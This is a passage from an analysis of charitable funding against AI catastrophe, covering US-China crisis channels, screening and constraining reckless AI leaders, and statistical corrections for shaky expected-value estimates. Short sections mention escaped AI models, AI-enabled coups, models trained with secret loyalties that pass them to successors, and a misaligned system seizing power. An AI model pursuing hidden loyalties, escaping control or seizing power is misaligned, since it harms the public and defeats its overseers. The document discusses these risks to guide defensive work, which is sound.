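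Official talks have a better documented record. NCAFP's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* describes an audit of nearly 1,000 commitments the two countries made to each other between 2010 and 2016. It credits the dialogue with progress on economic stability, public health, law enforcement and nuclear waste. But governments paid for those talks, and keeping promises about nuclear waste is only indirect evidence that the two countries would avoid a war over Taiwan.

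### Crisis channels and research

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain naval movements that the other side might have misread. This shows how a communication channel could prevent a war, though nobody can prove that war would have followed without it. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

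Governments own the hotlines, so donors can pay only for work that supports them. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists $400,000 for the organisation Inter Mediate to strengthen crisis channels between four pairs of rivals, including the United States and China. A funder concerned with AI could pay for exercises in which former officials from both countries practise using the new incident channel to deal with an escaped AI model. The exercises might be a cheap way to discover that the two sides disagree about what counts as an incident.

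Research is the hardest kind of spending to evaluate. The MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million on reducing nuclear dangers between 2015 and 2020, ten times the standard increment. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that outside evaluators in 2020 credited grantees with making useful policy proposals, achieving small reductions in nuclear material and keeping lines of communication open. But the evaluators saw no way for the programme to reach its main goals, which were a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation made its final grants in the field by 2023.

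Funders of policy advice also need to know which policies to recommend. 80,000 Hours notes that scholars disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomatic contact make countries more peaceful. More nuclear weapons may make a great-power war less likely but far deadlier if it happens. Funding exercises and communication channels is safer than funding campaigns for a particular foreign policy, because exercises and channels can help leaders of any political view avoid a war that neither side wants. But they will do little to stop a leader who wants war, and 80,000 Hours thinks a national leader's deliberate decision is the more likely cause of the next great-power war.

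### Private money and state spending

MacArthur had supplied roughly a third of the private money in nuclear security, and its exit left the field with about $30–40 million a year. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected new funders to replace all but about $5 million a year of the lost money. In 2025, Carnegie and several partners started a consortium with up to $10.2 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and it gave out $5.4 million despite finding more than $68 million in promising proposals. Longview raises money for such work, so it has reason to find proposals promising, but the field could clearly use another $10 million.

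The $8.2 million Carnegie announced in January 2026 includes about $3 million for projects that the consortium selected, so adding the two announcements together would count that money twice. Not every grant is relevant to preventing war, either. One funds training for journalists, and another funds modelling of what would happen after a nuclear war.

States spend far more. 80,000 Hours guesses that about 13,000 people in American government, universities and think tanks do work that bears on the most important questions about great-power war, and that including other countries could double or triple that number. Assuming an illustrative $250,000 per person, 13,000 people cost $3.25 billion a year, and three times as many cost nearly $10 billion. Someone who believes that deterrence prevents war could also count the American military budget, which was $801 billion in 2021.

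| What the total includes | Spending over two years | Increase from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Private funders of nuclear security | $80 million | 12.5% |
| The same, plus about a tenth of the American work | $800 million | 1.25% |
| All relevant government and academic work worldwide | $20 billion | 0.05% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. Most state spending leaves the donor's opportunities open, since a diplomat's salary, for example, does not fund a meeting that only unofficial visitors can attend. But governments do hold war games, train experts on China and run some dialogues, so a donor who funds more of these will achieve less per dollar.

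### When to count benefits outside AI

Reducing the risk of war might do more good overall than working directly on AI, even if it reduces AI risk only a little per dollar, because war also raises the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and future technologies. 80,000 Hours counts five such risks, including AI, but guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk by that amount. If work on war had a tenth of the effect of direct work on each of the five risks, it would be half as good as direct work.

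That comparison overstates the value of work on war, because only part of each risk depends on war. Suppose a sum of money could cut AI risk directly by 1%, or the chance of war by 0.1%. If a tenth of AI risk depends on war, reducing the chance of war cuts AI risk by 0.01%, a hundredth as much as the direct work. If war drove a tenth of each of five equally large risks, the total effect would be a twentieth of the direct work's. For work on war to match direct work, war would have to drive far more than a tenth of these risks or be much easier to prevent than 80,000 Hours thinks.

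A fund whose donors gave to reduce AI risk should leave out the other benefits of avoiding war, except to choose between projects that reduce AI risk equally. A funder who wants to save lives by any means should include them, along with the side benefits of every other option. For example, securing model weights also hinders terrorists, and an audit may catch a developer neglecting risks other than misalignment.

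On the central values below, $10 million cuts the chance of war from 20% to 19.99%. If such a war would kill 10 million people on average, that saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. The 10 million figure is illustrative and far below the 66 million who died in the Second World War. The same grant also lowers AI risk by 0.025 basis points, which saves 20,000 lives in expectation if an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The lives saved from war add only 5% to that. With R at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI benefit falls to about 1,500 lives, and the war benefit adds two thirds. The benefits outside AI are therefore decisive mainly for people who doubt that AI is very dangerous.

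A funder who cares most about the distant future would also count the chance that a war itself ruins that future, which 80,000 Hours estimates at between 0.05% and 2% this century. If the grant affects only about a tenth of that risk, because its influence fades after about a decade, including this effect adds a benefit equal to between 1% and 40% of the AI benefit.

### Values for the comparison

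The aim is for American and Chinese leaders to have crisis channels and expert contacts that they trust enough to use in an emergency. All the values are illustrative. The central value of f, 10%, comes from the worked example, and the high value of f includes tension short of war. If a quarter of the risk of war comes from accidents and misunderstandings, and good channels would prevent a fifth of those wars, s is 5%.

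Suppose there is a 20% chance that the funded work produces something both governments adopt, a 10% chance that they would not have arranged it themselves, and a 50% chance that it still works when a crisis comes. Multiplying these gives p = 1%.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (pathway share) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| s (effect size) | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| p (added probability) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
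| Current spending per year | $10 billion | $400 million | $40 million |
| Years to effect | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Reduction in risk, with R at 5% | 0.00005 basis points | 0.025 basis points | 0.7 basis points |

The delays vary because an exercise can expose a faulty procedure within a year, while trust takes longer to build. Six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the test ban.

At the central values, an extra $10 million increases spending by 1.25% and removes 0.05% of the pathway's risk, which gives a tractability of 0.04. Doubling all spending over the two years would remove almost 3% of the risk, which is equivalent to making the intended change about 55 percentage points more likely. That looks optimistic for a problem that governments have worked on for decades, even before discounting for the long causal chain. Narrower work on AI incidents might do better, since it could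 help contain an escaped system even if the two countries were never close to war.

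## Keeping reckless or malevolent people from controlling AI

Some researchers want to influence who controls the most capable AI systems, and how much any one of those people can do alone, because other safeguards can fail when the people in charge are reckless or malevolent. A crisis channel cannot restrain a leader who wants a war, and a warning about a misaligned model achieves nothing if the head of the company ignores it.

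### The argument about malevolent leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that malevolent people in power endanger humanity's long-term future. It defines malevolence as high levels of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness without guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering). Mild forms of these traits are common, but Althaus and Baumann worry about extreme cases, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

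People with these traits often crave power and may be unusually good at getting it. In power, they make wars, arms races and totalitarian rule more likely, so malevolence is a risk factor in the same sense as great-power war. These traits also raise the risk of misaligned AI directly, because someone who enjoys extreme risks is more likely to skip precautions and ignore warning signs while building a powerful system. According to Althaus and Baumann, the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broader risk factors such as war is fairly weak.

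They apply the three criteria in prose, without scores. The scale could be enormous, because a dictator with advanced AI might never lose power. On neglectedness, they think tens of millions of people already fight extremism or promote stable government, but hardly anyone is developing tests of malevolence that a clever candidate cannot cheat. The case is weakest on tractability, because such tests may be hard to develop and institutions might refuse to use them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* also reports very little work on the subject, but ranks it below the organisation's top problems because the organisation has found fewer good opportunities there, so the field may be neglected partly because there is less useful work to do.

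### Coups with AI instead of soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, about a small group having sole use of far more capable AI than anyone else has, and about AI systems with secret loyalties. For example, an employee of an AI developer could train a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to behave normally, and the model could pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build.

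In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours counts the problem among the world's most pressing. It knows of only a few dozen people working on it and says it is too early to tell how tractable the problem is. Nearly everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in preventing an AI-enabled coup. But someone already in charge may remove a safeguard that gets in the way.

### How much of this counts towards R

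R excludes coups carried out with obedient AI, because they are deliberate misuse. A leader adds to R by deploying a system despite signs that it is misaligned. The people most likely to do this are not always malevolent. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, and so has a selfish reason to take signs of disobedience seriously. A well-meaning optimist who fears that a rival will deploy first may be quicker to dismiss those signs, and a test for sadism would not exclude that person.

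The two harms overlap a little. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself.

The leader's character probably makes no difference to most of R, because either nobody notices the danger in time or any leader under the same competitive pressure would have gone ahead. But leaders sometimes heed warnings, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the person in charge sees a clear warning before 40% of catastrophes, and a more careful leader would have stopped in a fifth of those cases, then more careful leadership would avert 8% of R. Adding 2% for coups that misaligned AI exploits gives an f of 10%, or 50 basis points of risk.

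Counting misuse would make the pathway much larger. If there were also a 3% chance of a catastrophe in which people deliberately use AI to seize power, and the measures below could restrain the people behind 80% of that risk, misuse would add 240 basis points. The 3% and 80% are illustrative.

### Leaders who died in office

Simply comparing economic growth under different leaders cannot show whether leaders matter, since a recession can bring a government down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

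If leaders made no difference, these changes would be no larger than those the same countries experienced at other times. In fact their variance was 31% larger. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points a year, so the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality is roughly

√(0.31 × 6² / 5) = 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

The 5 is the number of years in each average, and the formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

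The effect came from autocracies, where one standard deviation corresponded to 2.1 points. It was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In democracies, a leader's death made no detectable difference. Jones and Olken also found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, though wars are so rare that the study could have missed an effect.

Economic growth is a very different outcome from AI catastrophe, and the sample included no company heads. Still, the result bears on the objection that institutions matter more than character. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. The deaths suggest that both sides are partly right, since character matters where institutions are weak. Some AI companies resemble countries with weak institutions. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most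 of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him.

A funder could respond by choosing better leaders or by constraining all of them. The second is more promising because bad leaders are hard to identify. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth, and could distinguish only about 45 of 650 leaders' contributions from zero. A country's average growth under a leader was almost useless as a guide to the leader's contribution because it mostly reflected luck. Anyone screening candidates would also lack the hindsight that Easterly and Pennings had.

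### What personality tests can and cannot do

Employers have used integrity tests for decades to screen out applicants who might steal or break rules. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 104 studies of these tests in 2012. Scores correlated at 0.42 with misconduct that employees admitted to, but at only 0.15 with misconduct in their employers' records. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that rejecting the worst-scoring tenth of applicants would exclude about 15% of the worst-behaved tenth, compared with 10% from rejecting a tenth at random.

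Those studies covered ordinary jobs and ordinary misconduct. A test for people who might gain control of powerful AI would probably do worse, because the candidates would have more to gain from cheating. Most tests of dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can lie. A standard checklist for psychopathy also adds points for impulsiveness, although a callous person with good self-control is probably more dangerous. *Reimagining malevolence* says that such tests identify the most visibly harmful people, who are not necessarily the most harmful. Former colleagues could rate the candidate instead, but a manipulative person may have charmed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but they would need much more research.

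Even a very good test would wrongly flag many harmless people. Suppose one candidate in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 9 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones. Althaus and Baumann also worry that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. That objection seems decisive against letting any government bar people from office because of a personality score. It has less force against a company that uses a test as one piece of evidence when filling a few senior posts. However, a company that turns away ruthless candidates may lose ground to rivals that hire them.

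### Vetting and limits on authority

Vetting can examine people's past conduct instead of their personalities. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and review medical records. Few people would accept this for a routine job, but it might be reasonable for those who can copy or retrain a frontier model. The American state laws on frontier AI do not require such vetting, and Thiergart thought government clearances were too slow for the industry.

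Vetting is hardest to apply to the person at the top. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Lau and colleagues report that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

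Boards may find it easier to block a single decision than to dismiss a leader. OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release. A company could go further and require approval from two executives who cannot dismiss each other before any deployment that its safety staff oppose. The state laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but let them decide who has the final say.

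### Protecting people who speak up

A second executive can block a dangerous deployment only if they know about the danger, and they often hear about it from staff with a lot to lose. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws would have given him little protection, because they cover reports of illegal conduct and deploying a dangerous model may be legal.

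California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects employees who tell the authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem in another team's model may have no protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

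A federal bill would protect all current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report lawbreaking, security flaws or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Crowell & Moring see openings for bipartisan AI laws in the new Congress but call their timing uncertain.

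Even a good law may not reassure people who are thinking of speaking up, because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. Donors can help by paying for lawyers for people who speak up, which does not require Congress to act.

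### Looking for hidden loyalties

Researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find aims that somebody has hidden in a model. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

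This is encouraging, but a plotter inside a developer could hide a loyalty more carefully or tamper with the audit. Access is also a problem. The Illinois audit law does not expressly let auditors run their own tests, so they could be in the same position as the team that failed. Better tests for planted loyalties may also expose aims that arose by accident in training.

### Values for the comparison

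The funded work aims to get the leading developers to require a second approval for deployments that safety staff oppose, protect all staff who report dangers, and let outsiders check models for hidden aims. All the values are illustrative. If somebody reports the warning 60% of the time, a person with the power to stop the deployment acts on half of those reports, and half of those decisions survive the leader's attempts to reverse them, s is 15%. If there is a 10% chance that the leading developers adopt these rules in time with the funded work behind them, and a 20% chance that, having adopted them, they would not have done so without that work, p is 2%.

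A forum post also called *Extreme power concentration* names only three groups that do most of the work on that subject, including the writer's own. Twenty full-time staff would cost $5 million a year. The central figure for current spending doubles this to include legal help for whistleblowers and work on how AI companies govern themselves, and the low column also includes developers' own spending.

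| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (pathway share) | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| s (effect size) | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| p (added probability) | 0.1% | 2% | 4% |
| Current spending per year | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Years to effect | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Reduction in risk, with R at 5% | 0.0001 basis points | 0.15 basis points | 2 basis points |

Under the central estimates, an extra $10 million would raise spending over two years by half, from $20 million to $30 million, and remove 0.3% of the pathway's risk. If risk reduction is logarithmic in spending, this implies a tractability of about 0.007. The field is far less crowded than security or audits, but the extra money would reduce risk only modestly because so little of this work has a record of success.

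If misuse counted too, and the measures worked equally well against it, the central estimate would rise from 0.15 to 0.87 basis points, well above the 0.3 for security. But the measures might work less well against misuse, because someone determined to misuse AI would fight the rules harder than someone who was carelessly optimistic about it. If they were a third as effective, the total would be 0.39. The estimate for security would also rise, because many thieves would steal a model to misuse it.

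## Correcting expected values that rest on thin evidence

The estimates for security, audits, an international agreement, war and leadership all multiply several guesses, so an error in one guess changes the result by the same factor. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), published in April by a first-year university student choosing a career, contains such an error. Hazem calculated that one new AI safety researcher does as much good as a donor who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The calculation used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe and credited that figure to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. Samotsvety's published estimate, from 2022, was 25%, which is 33 times as high.

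A member of the group pointed out the error nearly six weeks later and said that even the group's lowest individual forecast was above 0.75%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where the number came from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The incorrect figure had looked reasonable because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. Hazem's result is roughly proportional to this input, so the correct figure would raise it from $5.1 million to about $170 million.

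Anyone could look up what Samotsvety had said, but Hazem also assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, which nobody has measured. That figure was the low end of a range one forum commenter had suggested. Hazem tried to allow for such gaps by choosing cautious values throughout, but cautious values don't help a funder compare a shaky estimate with a solid one.

### Why an unbiased estimate can still mislead

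In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky responded to donors who had criticised GiveWell for preferring well-tested programmes to speculative ones with higher estimated value. He said these donors were ranking charities by rough calculations and ignoring how rough each one was.

His simplest example compares a restaurant that has 200 online reviews averaging 4.75 stars with one that has three reviews averaging 5. Most people would trust the first more, though a ranking by average score puts the second on top. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews falls to 3.97 and the one with 200 falls only to 4.70.

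The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the new evidence. Projects of ordinary value are much more common than extraordinary ones, so a very high estimate is more likely to come from overestimating an ordinary project than from assessing an extraordinary one, even if the method is as likely to produce an underestimate as an overestimate. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, compared this to IQ tests, where we should expect somebody who scores 150 on one test to score lower on the next.

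Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the correction for GiveWell. It assumes that the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve. Each gets a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

corrected estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

The correction pulls an estimate towards the prior, which statisticians call shrinkage. It barely changes a precise estimate but moves a very imprecise one close to the prior. The variance of the corrected estimate is 1 / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance).

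Ord agreed with the correction but thought Karnofsky had confused maximising expected value with treating a raw number as an expected value. He argued that the first is still the right aim and that the second is the mistake. Amodei took Karnofsky to be making a broader practical claim, that explicit calculations are usually too hard to get right and that intuition and rules of thumb tend to be more reliable.

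### Two estimates that change places

Cost-effectiveness can vary by factors of ten or more, so the formula is easier to apply to its logarithm. On a log10 scale, 0 stands for a typical project, 1 for a project ten times as cost-effective, and 2 for one 100 times as cost-effective. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of projects are then between a third and three times as cost-effective as the typical project.

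Estimate A puts one project at 100 times the norm, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. That is a factor of 32, about the size of the error in Hazem's input. Estimate B puts another project at 6.3 times the norm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten. The prior's weight is 1 / 0.5² = 4.

| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 100 times the norm | 6.3 times |
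| On the log10 scale | 2 | 0.8 |
| Weight of the estimate | 1 / 1.5² = 0.44 | 1 / 0.5² = 4 |
| Corrected value on the log10 scale | 0.44 × 2 / 4.44 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.8 / 8 = 0.4 |
| Median after correction | 1.6 times the norm | 2.5 times |
| Mean after correction | 2.9 times the norm | 3.5 times |

Before the correction, A looked 16 times as good as B, but afterwards B is ahead.

The means are higher than the medians because converting back from logarithms stretches the upper half of the curve. A project that is equally likely to achieve a tenth of the norm or ten times the norm averages 0 on the log scale, but its mean is about five times the norm. After correction, A is still more uncertain than B, with a standard deviation of 0.47 against 0.35, so its mean rises further above its median. A funder who maximises expected value should compare means, and the gap between A and B is much smaller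 in means than in medians.

Many analysts instead cut a suspicious estimate by some round figure. If they cut both estimates by 90%, A is still 16 times as good as B. Even if they cut only A's estimate, A scores 10 to B's 6.3. In its post, GiveWell objects that such discounts have no definite relation to how rough the estimate is or how far it is from the prior.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. If five options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.16 too high on average. The figure is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten.

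Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option.
2. Its true value is no higher than the truly best option's.
3. So its overestimate, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large as the truly best option's.
4. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's average overestimate therefore can't be below zero.

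Builders face the same problem when the lowest bid wins a contract, because the winner has probably underestimated the cost. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chosen option may still be the right one. The mistake is to expect it to do as well as estimated.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, an analyst with the same errors picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation.

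For AI interventions, the errors could easily have a standard deviation of a factor of ten (1 on a log10 scale). If five such interventions were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest estimate would typically look about 14 times as good as it was. But the errors are partly shared, and Smith and Winkler found that shared errors weaken the curse. For example, Hazem's 33-fold error in R would not change the ranking of AI interventions, though it badly distorted the comparison with GiveWell's charities.

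Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can change which option ranks first. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which shows that the option that looks best can be predictably the wrong choice when some assessments are much less reliable than others, as with estimates A and B. In a list that mixes well-tested and speculative projects, the speculative ones will tend to fill both the top and the bottom.

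Relying on intuition does not avoid the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal judgements also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. A grantmaker who reads 50 proposals and funds the one that feels best has also selected for overestimates, and has no standard deviation to correct them with.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate towards a prior before choosing. If the prior is right, the chosen option will on average do as well as its adjusted estimate. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

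### Where a prior can come from

A prior needs a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. Karnofsky asked whether a charity that treats intestinal worms belongs with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with all altruistic spending. Nobody had the average for any of these groups. BeerAdvocate knew the average for its beers, but it still had to decide how many imaginary reviews to add. When it apparently reduced that number, its rankings changed dramatically.

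David Barry, another commenter on the post, calculated how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved for charities that treat a parasitic disease, and assumed that this put them in the top 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, but for about $260 if it varies by a factor of 10.

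The ranking of A and B is just as sensitive to the prior standard deviation. If it is 0.61 instead of 0.5, their means are equal, at about 4.5 times the norm. If it is 1, A's mean is 26 times the norm and B's is 7.4, although B still has the slightly higher median. Nobody could tell from past grants whether the right figure is 0.5 or 0.61.

AI catastrophes have no close reference class. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, rules out randomised trials because nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. Forecasters' track records don't help much either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The paper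 also warns that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones.

The intermediate steps do have records, of past bills, treaties and audits, and an analyst can use these to set separate priors for p and s. Where the records show how much similar campaigns added, the analyst can shrink a campaigner's optimistic p towards that amount before multiplying.

Other people's estimates of the whole effect are a weaker source. NunoSempere estimated that AI safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of existential risk reduction. This assumed that the AI safety community had reduced the risk by 0.01% to 2% in total, and had 300 to 10,000 members with average careers so far of three to seven years. At that cost, $10 million buys between 0.008 and 5.6 basis points. If this range covers 90% of the possibilities, the prior has a median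 of about 0.2 basis points and a standard deviation of 0.86 on the log10 scale.

After correction, an estimate with an error of 1.5 would sit about a quarter of the way from that median to its raw value. But the range describes uncertainty about the average researcher, so the prior for a single project should be wider. The range also rests on guesses about the same unmeasured effects. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller than NunoSempere assumed and had reduced the risk by more.

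Published estimates need checking before anyone uses them as a prior. NunoSempere also cites default values from a Rethink Priorities model, in which spending $8–20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point. Unless the 0.6% is a misprint, the stated cost is about 80 times too low. This error is larger than the one in Hazem's article.

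Some people say they have no useful prior and will take the estimate more or less literally. Karnofsky thinks this is a mistake because everyone has some experience of how much their actions usually achieve. Another problem is that, without a prior, a funder who went by the mean would give all their money to A simply because so little is known about it. The mean of estimate A would be about 39,000 times the norm rather than 100, since an error curve that wide includes a small chance of values in the millions.

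### Could a strong prior rule out a great success?

A prior can also be too confident. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, only about one project in 32,000 achieves 100 times the norm, and about one in a billion achieves 1,000 times. If even a few past grants did as well as the grant for the Harvard study of Soviet nuclear weapons seems to have done, a bell curve makes great successes far too rare.

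Ord raised a version of this objection in 2011. He accepted a log-normal prior (a bell curve on a log scale) as a useful approximation for health programmes in poor countries, but said that it fails at both ends. Some programmes save as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness infinite. Others do harm, and negative values have no logarithm, so the prior cannot represent a project that increases AI risk.

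Suppose that 1% of projects achieve exactly 100 times the norm, while the other 99% follow the original prior. After the correction, A's mean is 5.1 times the norm and B's is 3.6. A gains more because its rough estimate means it could still be one of the rare successes, whereas the more precise estimate almost rules this out for B. A is the better choice whenever more than about one project in 350 is that successful.

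Karnofsky worries that weak priors favour whoever makes the biggest claim. His extreme example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to do immense harm unless you hand over $10. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this time on a linear scale, and the claim is X with an error that is also X. The corrected value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so exaggeration makes the threat less persuasive. Ord replied that normal and log-normal priors are wrong for such cases.

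Both have a point, but a funder can learn from the correction without settling the matter. Under the priors tried here, A's sixteenfold lead shrinks to between a slight disadvantage and a 3.5-fold advantage. A's raw lead is therefore a poor reason to reject B when the evidence for A is so thin. More evidence could still show that A is one of the exceptions, so the correction doesn't justify dismissing it for good.

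Karnofsky gives most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support. If nine independent estimates all put A at 100 times the norm, each with an error of 1.5, their average has an error of 0.5. Under the original prior, A's median then rises from 1.6 to 10 times the norm. Averaging reduces the error less if the nine analysts all copy the same R and the same guess about tractability, because their estimates are not independent. Agreement between the three-factor calculation and the direct estimate is also weak support if one person chose the inputs for both.

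### When to find out more before choosing

A funder can also pay for better evidence before choosing. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision. Suppose that the world is in one of two equally likely states, and that the two options do different amounts of good in each:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Option B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
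| Better option in each state | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A funder who doesn't know the state should pick A, which has an expected value of 5. If the funder could learn the state before choosing, they would pick A in state 1 and B in state 2. The expected value, calculated before the state is revealed, would then be 7, so the information is worth 2. If returns are linear, a funder with $10 million could spend up to about $2.9 million on a study that reveals the state, because the remaining $7.1 million would still do as much good as spending the full $10 million on A.

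Real studies are less reliable. If a study identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, the funder should act on its result and can expect 5.8, so the study is worth 0.8. If it is right only 60% of the time, A is the better choice whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing even though it makes the funder better informed. In this example, a study has to be right more than two thirds of the time to be worth anything.

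The same reasoning shows which unknowns are worth paying to investigate. Since R usually doesn't change the ranking of AI interventions, learning its exact value would mainly help a funder who is also considering other causes. For a security project, asking developers whether they would install a component costs almost nothing, and their answers could triple the central estimate or reduce it to nearly zero.

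Uncertain projects often have the highest value of information. After the original correction, estimate A had a mean of 2.9 and B had a mean of 3.5, so a funder deciding immediately would choose B. But there is a 23% chance that A's true value is above 3.5, and learning A's true value before choosing would raise the expected result from 3.5 to about 4.5. It is therefore often sensible to investigate a very high estimate that rests on thin evidence. Karnofsky complained that people who rank projects by raw estimates have no reason to pay for such checks.

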